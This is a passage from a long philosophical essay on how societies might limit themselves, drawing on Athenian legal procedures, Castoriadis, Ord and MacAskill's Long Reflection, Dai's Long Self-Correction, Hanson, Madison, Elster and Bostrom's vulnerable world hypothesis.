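The best-known Athenian example is the *graphe paranomon*, the indictment of a citizen for proposing an unlawful decree. Any citizen could bring it, even after the Assembly had passed the decree, and swearing that he would do so suspended the decree until the trial. A court of at least 500 citizens chosen by lot heard both sides and voted within a day. If the court convicted, the decree lapsed and its proposer usually paid a fine. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes was also fined, which discouraged frivolous cases.

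The jurors had no higher authority than the people who had voted for the decree, and some of them had probably voted for it themselves. But they decided later, in smaller numbers and under oath, after hearing a prepared case against it. Castoriadis described the procedure as the people appealing against its own decision to a random sample of itself, once passions had cooled. Under two other procedures, Athenians could prosecute someone for deceiving the people or for proposing an unsuitable law, even if that law broke no existing rule.

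Rousseau thought that only "a people of gods" could exercise every power of government directly. La Vie des idées (2008), a French review, replies that ordinary people did so in Athens. Its citizens kept control of their officials by giving them short terms, rotating the posts and dismissing those who displeased them.

Castoriadis considered tragedy the most important of the four institutions. The legal procedures dealt with a bad proposal after someone had made it, whereas tragedy might influence the people who would vote on the next one. The city organised the performances as a public competition, and Castoriadis thought they showed citizens that nobody controls the consequences of their actions. In Aeschylus' *The Persians*, for example, King Xerxes ruins his own side by overreaching.

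Castoriadis's main example was Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury Polynices, who died attacking the city, and Polynices' sister Antigone buries him anyway. Hegel read the play as a conflict between the family and the state. Castoriadis thought that Creon and Antigone were both right in what they defended but shared a fault, which the Greeks called *monos phronein*, being wise alone. Creon's son Haemon admits that he can't show where his father's reasoning goes wrong, but still asks him to listen to other people.

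In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Haemon advises Creon to listen to others rather than assume that he alone is right. A civilisation with nobody outside to check its reasoning could follow this advice, because it can do so before it knows where it is wrong. But Creon had Haemon to disagree with him. If everyone in a civilisation shares a mistake, nobody will dissent, and a willingness to listen will not help.

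It is also unclear how much tragedy restrained the Athenians. In the winter of 416–415 BC they killed the men of Melos, a small island that had refused to join their empire, and enslaved the women and children. The following spring Euripides staged *Trojan Women*, which shows the brutality of the Greeks after they take Troy. Castoriadis thought Euripides was telling the Athenians "this is the monster that you are". A few months later the Athenians sent a great fleet to conquer Sicily, and they lost nearly all of the ships.

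### Two votes that Athens regretted

In 427 BC the city of Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, surrendered to Athens after a revolt. The Athenian historian Thucydides describes in his third book how the Assembly voted in anger to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many Athenians thought it monstrous to destroy a whole city rather than only the guilty, and the authorities reopened the debate.

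Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, argued that they should keep to their decision. He said a city is better off with bad laws that it never changes than with good ones that have no force. Diodotus, who narrowly won the debate, answered that haste and anger are the greatest obstacles to good judgement. He appealed to Athens's interests rather than to pity, arguing that no rebels would surrender if they expected to die whatever they did.

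The Assembly sent a second ship, about a day and a night behind the first. Mytilene's envoys gave the crew wine and barley and promised a large reward if they arrived in time, so the men ate at their oars and slept in turns. The first crew had not hurried to deliver such an order. Even so, the Athenian commander had read the order and was about to carry it out when the second ship arrived. Athens still executed those it considered most responsible, more than a thousand by Thucydides' figure.

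Mytilene is a very good example for Castoriadis. Its envoys lobbied for a second debate, but nobody with power over Athens demanded one, and Diodotus changed the vote by appealing to aims his audience already had. The case also shows a danger of self-binding, which means making a decision hard for one's later self to undo. Cleon was in effect defending self-binding, and the Athenians would have carried out the massacre if they had been better at it.

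The second case had the opposite outcome. In 406 BC an Athenian fleet won a battle near the islands of Arginusae, but after a storm it failed to rescue the sailors from its own wrecked ships. The historian Xenophon reports in the *Hellenica* (1.7) that a councillor named Callixenus proposed that the Assembly decide the fate of all eight generals in a single vote, without separate trials. Euryptolemus and some others indicted him for making an unlawful proposal, the offence the *graphe paranomon* was meant to prosecute.

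The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to prevent the people from doing whatever they wished. Another speaker then moved that the Assembly judge the objectors by the same vote as the generals, and the objectors withdrew their indictment. Some of the presiding officers refused to put Callixenus's motion to a vote, but the crowd frightened all of them except Socrates into giving way. Euryptolemus proposed separate trials and at first seemed to have won, but after an objection the Assembly voted again and condemned all eight generals. The city executed the six who were in Athens; the other two had stayed away. Not long afterwards the Athenians repented and voted to prosecute Callixenus and others for deceiving them.

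The device that Castoriadis admired was available, and citizens used it correctly. It failed because the people it was supposed to restrain could threaten the men who had used it. A court sitting a week later might have acquitted some of the generals, but the indictment never reached a court. The Athenians came to regret both votes, but while a faster ship could still catch the order sent in 427, the generals were already dead by the time the Athenians regretted the vote of 406.

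### The limits Athens adopted after 403

Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC and backed a violent oligarchy there, which Athenian democrats overthrew the next year. The restored democracy put new limits on its Assembly. It separated laws, which were general and permanent, from decrees, which dealt with particular matters, and ruled that no decree could override a law. A law aimed at one person needed the votes of at least 6,000 citizens in a secret ballot.

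The Assembly also gave up making laws by its own vote. It could start the process, but *nomothetai*, lawmakers drawn from the citizens who had sworn the jurors' oath, made the decision. The proposer had to display his text in public beforehand, and the Assembly chose advocates to defend the existing law against him. About fifty years later, the Assembly stopped trying major political cases and left them to the courts, according to the historian Mogens Herman Hansen in *The Athenian Democracy in the Age of Demosthenes* (1991).

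These rules resemble the modern separation of powers, though citizens still filled all the bodies involved. The rules forced them to wait, to publish what they intended and to persuade a second group. With the rules in place, a repeat of the vote on the generals would have been much harder.

The restored democracy lasted until Macedon suppressed it in 322 BC. It is hard to know how much the new rules helped it last, because Athens had also lost its empire and had fewer chances to overreach. The juries were also fallible. In 399 BC one of them followed the proper procedure and still condemned Socrates to death.

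Athens is also an imperfect test of whether a society can manage with nobody above it. A Spartan king, Pausanias, helped to broker the settlement of 403, and the Athenians saw how badly they had overreached only after Sparta defeated them. A single worldwide civilisation would have no outsider to mediate its disputes or defeat it. The Athenians could run their procedures without Spartan help, but they might not have adopted them without first losing a war.

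### Choosing limits on production and technology

Castoriadis applied the same idea to the modern economy. In a 1989 interview in *The Rising Tide of Insignificancy*, he said that economic growth was wasting what the biosphere had accumulated over three billion years. He expected that if nothing changed, a government, perhaps a world government, would after some catastrophe ration petrol and clean air and treat anyone who protested as a public enemy. The alternative he saw was for rich countries to choose a frugal life and put "a radical check on technology and production". He thought either a dictatorship or a democratic humanity could impose such a check, but that a democratic humanity would first have to stop treating production and consumption as its central values.

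Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that tools defeat their purpose beyond a certain size or power. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he calculated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that time, at less than five miles an hour. Illich's criticism came from within, because he judged the car by speed, the drivers' own standard. He wanted citizens, rather than experts, to limit the power of tools through ordinary politics and law.

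The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis develops the point in *Limits* (2019), partly from Castoriadis. Kallis thinks that limits depend on what people want, whereas environmentalists often describe them as something in nature that humanity is about to hit. The earth holds more than enough coal and oil to do enormous damage, so they won't run out in time to prevent it, and people will have to decide to leave them in the ground. Ulrich Brand, Barbara Muraca, Éric Pineault and colleagues make a similar case in *From Planetary to Societal Boundaries* (2021). Earth scientists have proposed nine planetary boundaries, including ones for climate and biodiversity, within which humanity can live safely. Brand and colleagues argue that scientists can't settle alone how a society should live within these boundaries. They want societies to set their own boundaries collectively, including limits on the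 power of some people to harm others.

Kallis is right that the level of acceptable risk is a choice. But a society can democratically choose a fishing limit so high that the fishery collapses, and Brand and colleagues do not deny this. Self-limitation of this kind therefore needs accurate knowledge, which a vote does not supply, as well as political will.

Some writers find encouragement in nature. Post Carbon Institute's *Optimum Power* proposes an "optimum power principle", that natural and human systems tend to give up some power now to have more over a longer period. Its examples include the body's control of its temperature. But people don't decide their body temperature, so this is weak evidence that a society will decide to restrain itself. The same chapter cites work by Peter Turchin and colleagues on hundreds of agrarian societies, which grew and shrank in cycles averaging about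 300 years, but most of that shrinkage was involuntary.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this tradition to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They reject the idea that technological change is inevitable, and recommend capping resource use and favouring AI that works as a tool over AI that acts by itself. They also want developers to aim for enough instead of the maximum. Like Illich, they explain what a society might choose, which is easier than explaining why it would choose it. Castoriadis was gloomy about this because he thought that democratic procedures need citizens with independent judgement, and that modern society mostly produced "the greedy, the frustrated, and the conformist".

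### Limits that people can lift again

A society can later abandon any limit it has set for itself. Athens did so in 411 BC, as Thucydides relates in his eighth book. After the disaster in Sicily, conspirators who wanted to replace the democracy with an oligarchy murdered some opponents and frightened others into silence. They then called an Assembly outside the city, which first voted that anyone could make any proposal without fear of indictment under the *graphe paranomon*, and then handed power to a council of Four Hundred. Muñoz's sovereign does the same when he repeals the law against littering before he litters.

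A stricter rule would have usefully delayed the conspirators. But the Athenians could have repealed even a rule against repealing it, and terrified citizens might have voted for that too.

Castoriadis accepted this risk openly. In a passage Padilla quotes, he said that people have no final rule to save them from hubris, "no Ten Commandments, no Gospel". He blamed the fall of Athens on the Athenians' hubris and did not claim that better procedures would have saved them. He put more hope in *paideia*, the education of citizens, and thought that a democracy without it would last only a few years. But he saw that this education could not be dogmatic. Citizens who learned to obey the rules without thinking would follow them as a ritual. If they learned to think critically, they could understand why a limit mattered, but they could also find reasons to abandon it.

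There is a good case for accepting the risk that a society's limits on itself will fail. Anyone strong enough to make those limits permanent would be too strong for the society to limit. Belief in a divine law can also fade. If every arrangement can fail, a society may do better to know this and watch for the failure.

However, Athens had several chances to recover. It regained its democracy about a year after the vote of 411, lost it again in 404, and regained it in 403. The citizens who wrote the new rules had lived through the mistakes they were meant to prevent. A society that releases something it cannot take back may not have anyone left to write new rules.

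## The Long Reflection and the Long Self-Correction

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to put off irreversible choices and use the time to work out what it values. Dai would put off much the same choices on the grounds that people are not yet fit to make them.

### What would wait, and for how long

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then carry out the Long Reflection, and only then pursue its potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other permanent way. Existential security is a state in which this risk "is low and stays low", a phrase that *What is existential security* discusses. The risk must stay low because small yearly risks add up. If the risk in each year is r, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, humanity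 would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in a million.

The Reflection would delay only actions that could permanently settle much of humanity's future. Ord's examples in the book include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on a wide variety of new biological forms (quoted critically by the economist Robin Hanson in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, 2021). In a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord added humanity's spread through the galaxy and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Other technology would continue, including narrow and fairly safe tools such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. People could adopt even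 a radical technology before the Reflection ended if they judged it worthwhile after confirming that the risk was low, finding a safer version, or establishing that the risk was unavoidable.

Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. In his book, Ord wrote of centuries or more. In 2026 he thought thousands of years would be ideal, and that humanity could take at most millions before it began losing an appreciable part of its future. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compared this to the few minutes anyone should spend thinking before choosing a career. On his figures, the Earth has at least half a billion years left, so a million years would take at most 0.2 per cent of that time.

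MacAskill wants to wait because people have often been very confident of moral beliefs that now seem abominable. Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. People today presumably make errors as bad as his, and would do better to find them before spreading them across the galaxy. MacAskill said that telling obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". AI could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least for a very long time. He proposes no outside judge, and the nearest thing he offers to a test is agreement. If there is a correct moral view, he hopes that well-informed people with so much time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would begin to doubt that there was one.

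Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, draws a different lesson from Aristotle's example. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the Reflection might defend whatever theirs depended on. Suppose their society had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AIs on its way to safety. The philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude, perhaps unanimously, that those minds did not matter.

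### Flaws that more time would not mend

Dai asks when a pause in AI development would end and what it would be for. The usual answer is that people would use it to make AI safer, but Dai thinks that "humans aren't safe" either, whether as builders and overseers of powerful AI or as a model for its values. One commenter objected that supporters of a pause deliberately leave its purpose open because every proposed solution needs time, and Dai accepted this. Dai complains that the name "Long Reflection" seems to imply that people's main problem is too little time to think.

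In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July 2026, he lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI or more intelligent humans.

1. People have no workable moral framework, since the main theories all have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They do not realise how bad they are at either.
4. Morality in practice is a kind of competition for status, and in most places it discourages careful thought.
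5. People badly want things that only some of them can have, such as power and rank, but hardly ever discuss this when they plan for the future.
6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead them astray.
7. They do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they do not know how to fix many of the other flaws.
8. They do not see how flawed they are or how the problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

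The third flaw is arguably the worst, because it stops people from working on the others. A government that is bad at strategy can move slowly or ask for advice, but it will see no need to if it thinks it is good at strategy. Dai's evidence comes from people who were trying to do a great deal of good and, in Dai's view, took their own competence for granted. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was making money to give it away, and the exchange collapsed in 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out in its early years to build a safe superintelligence itself.

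Some commenters disputed the FTX example. One blamed fraud and bad incentives, and another pointed out that the disaster would not have happened if Bankman-Fried had followed the rules. They have a point, though people who break ordinary rules for the sake of a grand plan are often overconfident about it. A better objection is that competence varies, and a few people may have resolved enough philosophical questions to start building. But everyone else would have to identify those people, and people who are bad at philosophy may also be bad at judging who is good at it.

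Dai admits that the correction might fail, but he is hopeful because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which this happened, and to prevent anyone from gaining the power to derail it permanently, until humanity can rightly justify reshaping the universe as it wishes. However, it is hard to preserve these conditions without knowing which ones mattered. If people improved because rival churches and states argued with one another, a cautious civilisation should protect its disagreements. If they improved because they grew richer, a long halt to growth might end the improvement.

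Other people find the progress less mysterious. One commenter attributed it to technology, because machines made slavery less useful and cameras made it riskier for famous people to behave badly in public. The commenter thought people's circumstances had changed much more than their characters, and cited their treatment of animals as evidence. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, argues that cultural evolution explains how modern forms of moral improvement began. If either explanation is right, the progress might not continue in a society that had deliberately slowed down.

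### Survival first or correction first

Ord replied that he would endorse both proposals and saw them as parts of the same thing, since people would have to improve the abilities on Dai's list to reflect well. He would add scientific knowledge of what is possible and of the drawbacks of each route into the future. He had not thought explicitly about many of Dai's flaws when he wrote his book, and he was not sure how to give "humans are bad at philosophy" a definite meaning. His doubt is reasonable, since there is no other species to compare humans with, but the phrase could mean that people cannot reliably answer the questions they would need to answer before making an irreversible choice.

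Dai then disagreed with Ord's view that security should come before reflection. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only after it has largely finished correcting itself. Even if it were safe from every other danger, its own flaws might lead it to settle into a mistaken way of thinking that it could not escape, or to "just choose to end the process early out of collective overconfidence". Dai counts both as existential risks, because either could permanently destroy humanity's potential.

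Ord still thought his order was roughly right, though he granted that it was a simplification. He compared it to putting out the current fires and building good fire defences before settling down to think. He expected traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. He also favoured keeping the process informal, as philosophy has been for three thousand years, so that a badly designed structure could not doom it from the start.

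This answers the worry about settling into a mistake better than the worry about overconfidence. Ending the process might take only one decision, such as switching on a superintelligence, and people who wrongly believed they had finished would not see the danger. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed "illegible problems", which are crucially important but noticed by almost nobody. A civilisation that had solved every problem it could see would think it was ready, even if it had missed problems of this kind.

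Dai's order also has a problem. If correction takes thousands of years and humanity is not safe until the end, a yearly risk of only one in a thousand would probably destroy humanity first. Dai does not suggest neglecting other dangers in the meantime, so he and Ord could presumably start with the same work, but they would disagree later, when someone announced that humanity was secure.

Stocker has a different reason to doubt that security can come first. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single power with all the weapons, and the Reflection is supposed to examine whether to live under either. He thinks human enhancement is also a question for the Reflection, whereas MacAskill imagines people may already have used it to become better at reflecting. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Long reflection* raises the possibility that reducing risk and keeping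 options open conflict too often to be separate stages.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) raises a related objection, that anyone who defines existential risk as a loss of value has already adopted some group's values. Under Bostrom's original definition, it would be a catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would not feel any safer if they were protected from that. Ord could avoid this problem by aiming in the first stage only to prevent extinction and collapse, but then that stage would not cover the mistaken ways of thinking that Dai fears.

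### Who would notice the mistakes

Several commenters were more interested in who would do the correcting. One observed that what people call self-correction often comes from other people. In this commenter's view, society made moral progress because ideas spread slowly through a network of people with different blind spots, who could point out one another's errors, and a few hundred like-minded people in one building would be unlikely to make the same progress.

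In a whole civilisation, the other people are all members of it, so this is not an objection to the Long Self-Correction as Dai describes it. It does mean that people must continue to have different blind spots. The commenter worried that if society hands much of its thinking to AI, a few very prolific systems with similar opinions will dominate the network.

Another comment illustrates what an outsider could add. A man has to find the prime factors of a number about 600 digits long. After a century of computing he has found only 2 and 7, so he guesses that what remains is prime. The person who set the puzzle then gives him another divisor, and he checks that it works. Then the puzzle-setter hypnotises him into believing that the factors are 2 and 2. Even the best way of reflecting may miss something that somebody else knows, and anyone using it also has to distinguish help from manipulation.

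One reply was that a number's factors don't depend on what anyone thinks, while on some views of ethics the right values are whichever ones good reflection produces. Outside help is also easier to use in the puzzle than in ethics, because anyone can check a divisor by dividing, even if they could never have found it. Nobody has such a simple check for a claim about what humanity should value.

Another commenter argued that reasoning depends on "feedback from an external critic" and that the critic shapes the reasoner to suit himself. Anyone who accepts outside correction should therefore be careful whom he accepts it from. This objection applies whether or not a civilisation finds an outside authority, and nobody in the thread answered it directly.

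Part of an answer is that people can learn from events as well as from critics, as they did with cholera. One commenter argued that this kind of trial and error will correct mistakes by default, as long as they stay small and slow enough for people to survive them. Preventing the few irreversible errors might then be much easier than mending human nature. But people would have to recognise those errors in advance, which takes strategic judgement, and Dai thinks people overrate their own.

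The shortest objection was the question "how will we know when humans are safe?" Dai's post gives no test. One commenter proposed building one from history, and suggested that humans are unsafe when science and technology outrun the political and cultural ability to control them, or the reverse. Researchers might describe this tension in equations and test them against past events. They could call humanity safe when the model showed a system that was stable or oscillating regularly rather than chaotic. If they could find no such model, nobody could know for certain. Another commenter concluded that the answer was "never", which made the proposal a non-starter.

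A model of this kind would have trouble with the cases that matter most. Past events cannot show how people would handle a power that nobody has had before, and a tyranny can be very stable. Nobody in the thread proposes a better test, so Dai's fear of stopping too early remains unanswered there. Ord's case-by-case approach narrows the question from whether humanity is safe in general to whether one technology is safe enough to adopt, but the same people would still have to judge the answer.

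### A reflection that might never end

Hanson fears that the Reflection would go on too long. He argues that irreversible change is normal, because many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to a change that people could reverse only with enormous effort. A country that has rebuilt its cities around cars cannot easily go back, though nobody made that choice all at once. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would amount to world government.

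He also expects living under such a regime to change people's values. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker likewise wonders why people who had managed a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. He expects others, such as anyone who hoped to be first to explore the galaxy, to want to stop much sooner, and thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold them back.

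Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed a ban on all new technologies and choices until someone proves them safe or the Reflection ends. The book supports him, since it refers to bold actions that could lock in the future. MacAskill may have encouraged Hanson's reading when he spoke of taking tens of thousands of years "to not really do anything" about settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. But Ord's answer does not deal with the small changes. If people leave them alone, these changes may settle much of the future without any bold action that people could have delayed.

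In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse. Someone replied that reversal always depends on resources and coordination, and that with enough of both, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. The line is therefore not sharp, but people could still draw a useful one, since removing a mirror bacterium from the soil would be far harder than reversing a new marriage custom.

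Medicine would be a harder case. Another participant thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease and ageing while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that extended life beyond 120. Each new treatment would look like ordinary medicine, and patients would want it.

### Whether a culture can trust its own approval

Hanson's later theory of cultural drift gives a further reason to doubt that a single civilisation can correct itself. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for its speed. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into one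 world culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth, while activists change their norms quickly and for reasons that have little to do with survival.

Businesses still vary and fail, so technology and business methods keep improving. Hanson worries about norms that individuals cannot easily change alone, such as when to marry and how many children to have. He regards falling fertility as the clearest symptom. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling in number every twenty years, would then dominate the world within a few centuries.

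The members of a drifting culture might not notice the drift. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson lists changes in his own lifetime, including new norms about marriage and parenting and a decline in religion and patriotism. Nobody seems to have been in charge of choosing these changes or evaluating them afterwards. People whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. He adds in *Your conscience is not a moral oracle* that feelings of right and wrong come mostly from people's genes, parents and teachers. At best, these feelings show that a moral view has lasted, and they can't show even that for views that changed a generation ago. People used to learn by copying more successful societies, but this stops helping when only one culture is left.

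This is a serious problem for MacAskill's test of agreement. If everyone in the Reflection grew up in the same culture, their agreement might show only that they had similar teachers. It also weakens Ord and Dai's hope in past progress, since the people who call it progress were shaped by the changes they praise. A partial reply is that Olympe de Gouges argued from a principle the revolutionaries already held, so someone who approves of votes for women need not rely only on modern feelings.

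Hanson's standard is open to question. He judges cultures by whether they survive and spread, on the grounds that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything else. But a culture can spread by conquest, and few people would call it better for that. Sauer thinks the case for moral decline is weak. Selection was also never a good test of whether a society could handle a new and catastrophic power. It favoured peasant cultures that could cope with famine and war because both came often. No culture has yet had to handle mirror bacteria, and the first to fail might destroy its neighbours as well as itself.

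The loss of variety matters more here than the loss of selection, because a single world culture would have fewer people who see what others miss. Hanson thinks breaking the world into many small, isolated groups would help but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation.

Hanson can think of only three other solutions, all difficult. One is to let capitalism run everything. In the other two, groups would choose policies through betting markets, where people stake money on which policy will best serve a measurable goal, such as the group's survival or how soon a million people live in space. Traders would lose money when they were wrong, which is a better check than conscience on whether a policy will work. But people would have to choose the goal first, using the same drifting values that Hanson distrusts.

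## Divided powers, a world authority, and who would judge them

Ord and Dai would give people more time to judge themselves. Other thinkers assume that those who hold power need someone else to judge them, but disagree about who that should be. James Madison relied on rivalry between the parts of a government. Nick Bostrom considers putting an authority above all governments.

### Setting a government against itself

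In February 1788 the *New York Packet* printed *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States. Most historians credit it to James Madison. Madison thought written rules would not keep the branches of a government within their limits. He wanted to design the government's "interior structure" so that the branches would restrain one another.

The design works through self-interest. A president who enjoys his powers will veto a bill that takes them away, whether or not he is a good man. In *Federalist No. 51*, reprinted by Teaching American History, Madison writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He reasons that angels would need no controls if they governed, but men govern men, so a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself". Madison regarded the government's dependence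 on the people as the main control, and the rivalry between branches as an extra precaution.

Madison also considered protecting minorities through an outside authority that did not depend on the majority, such as a hereditary king. He thought this unsafe because the king might side with the majority or oppress everybody. He preferred a large republic, whose society he expected to be "broken into so many parts, interests, and classes of citizens" that a majority would seldom unite against a minority (quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 51*). Teaching American History's commentary, *Federalist 51*, concludes that only a large republic can govern itself without an outside authority.

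Castoriadis thought that democracy depended on citizens with independent judgement. Madison's scheme requires less of citizens, which is an advantage for a society that doubts its own character. But it limits each branch more than it limits the government as a whole, because each branch resists losing power to the others but has little reason to reduce the country's total power. For example, a president and a congress may quarrel for years over who controls an arsenal without either proposing to give it up.

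### Ulysses and his crew

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explained self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) with a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, but he knows their song will make him want to swim to their island, where he would die. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to be released. Hobbes thought that a man bound only to himself is not bound, and Ulysses avoids this problem by relying on his crew to keep him tied.

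Some political theorists see a constitution as a rope of this kind. A calm generation writes down basic rights and tells judges to strike down any law that violates them, in case a later generation panics. Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. The philosopher János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, reports Holmes's main answer, which is that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so rules that are hard to change give later generations a way to act together.

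The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison with Ulysses, notably in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). As Kis reports his view, a community that settles on a procedure has not bound itself as Ulysses did, because it has not ruled out any particular decision. If the worry is a passing panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it, and judges would not need the last word.

Waldron also thought that Ulysses could do two things that a political community cannot. Ulysses knows that he is sane now and will be enchanted later, so he can disown in advance whatever he will beg for. But a later majority that rejects the founders' view may be just as calm as they were and simply disagree. Ulysses also gives an exact order, to keep him tied until the ship has passed the island, and the crew only have to carry it out. The American constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments"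 without listing them, so judges have to decide which punishments those are. They are like a crew allowed to untie Ulysses whenever he seemed reasonable, who would be using their own judgement instead of his.

The Asilomar appeal on mirror life has the same difficulty, since whoever later judges the evidence of safety will decide whether the work goes ahead. A flat ban would be closer to Ulysses' order, but it could not take account of new evidence, and more exact instructions leave a society's successors less room to act on what they learn.

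Kis answers that Waldron's reasoning would also rule out elected parliaments, which Waldron accepts, because their members use their own judgement and most citizens may disagree with them. Rousseau concluded that a people who let representatives make their laws are not free. Anyone who thinks Rousseau was wrong must explain how people can govern themselves through the judgement of others, and Kis hopes that the same explanation will cover courts. He thinks one procedure can be more likely than another to produce correct decisions even when everyone involved is equally sane. He argues that a community can have good reason to bind itself to the better procedure, as long as its citizens keep control of their officials by some means other than exact orders.

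People who disagree about the right decision will often disagree about which procedure is more reliable, too. Waldron thought that such disagreement left no acceptable ground for limiting majority rule. The philosopher David Estlund points out that disagreement alone would not support such a strong conclusion, because some objections are crazy or vicious. Waldron needs every view about rights or justice to be open to a *reasonable* objection. His claim is more plausible when the question is how much risk is too much than when it is whether a bacterium would spread, because evidence can make some answers to the second question unreasonable.

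Elster later doubted his own comparison, conceding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often binding others. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on the debate, argues that both sides wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. If that is right, people born in 2080 could be committed to a limit on mirror life that they never chose, though somebody would still have to interpret it for them.

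### Mistakes that every part shares

In Homer, Ulysses plugs his crew's ears with wax. They can follow his order to keep him tied to the mast because they cannot hear the song. If they had heard it, they would have jumped overboard with him, whatever he had ordered.

Requiring several bodies to approve an experiment gives much more protection if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that three bodies must all approve an experiment, and that each wrongly approves one dangerous experiment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one dangerous experiment in a thousand. If they learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, they will approve one in ten, the same as a single body would.

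Real institutions are only partly independent of one another. Let s be the chance that all the bodies reviewing an experiment share a blind spot about it, and let q be the chance that each body independently errs when they don't share one. The chance that n bodies all wrongly approve the experiment is then s + (1 − s)qⁿ. If s is 5 per cent and q is 10 per cent, one body wrongly approves about 14.5 per cent of the time, three bodies about 5.1 per cent, and ten bodies still about 5 per cent. The first few checks are well worth having, but after that only people with different training or assumptions would reduce the risk much further.

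Madison relied on officials having conflicting aims, but such officials may still have the same knowledge. Rivalry may help a little, since an ambitious politician has a motive to look for his opponent's mistakes, though he is less likely to look for one he has made himself.

### The urn of inventions

Each branch of Madison's government can obstruct the others. Power is also divided among sovereign states, but any one of them can usually go ahead while the rest object. If twenty states each had an independent one-in-ten chance of deciding to build something dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any of them can act alone, someone will probably take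 even a very unwise step.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom credits this to luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom asks what would have happened next if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Atomic bombs in fact need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

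According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

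He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Imagined case | How the damage happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few individuals or small groups use a cheap, destructive technology | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| 2a | A safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking, or fear being attacked first | A world body that can restrain states |
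| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Rules that all states adopt and enforce |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people misjudge a hidden danger | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

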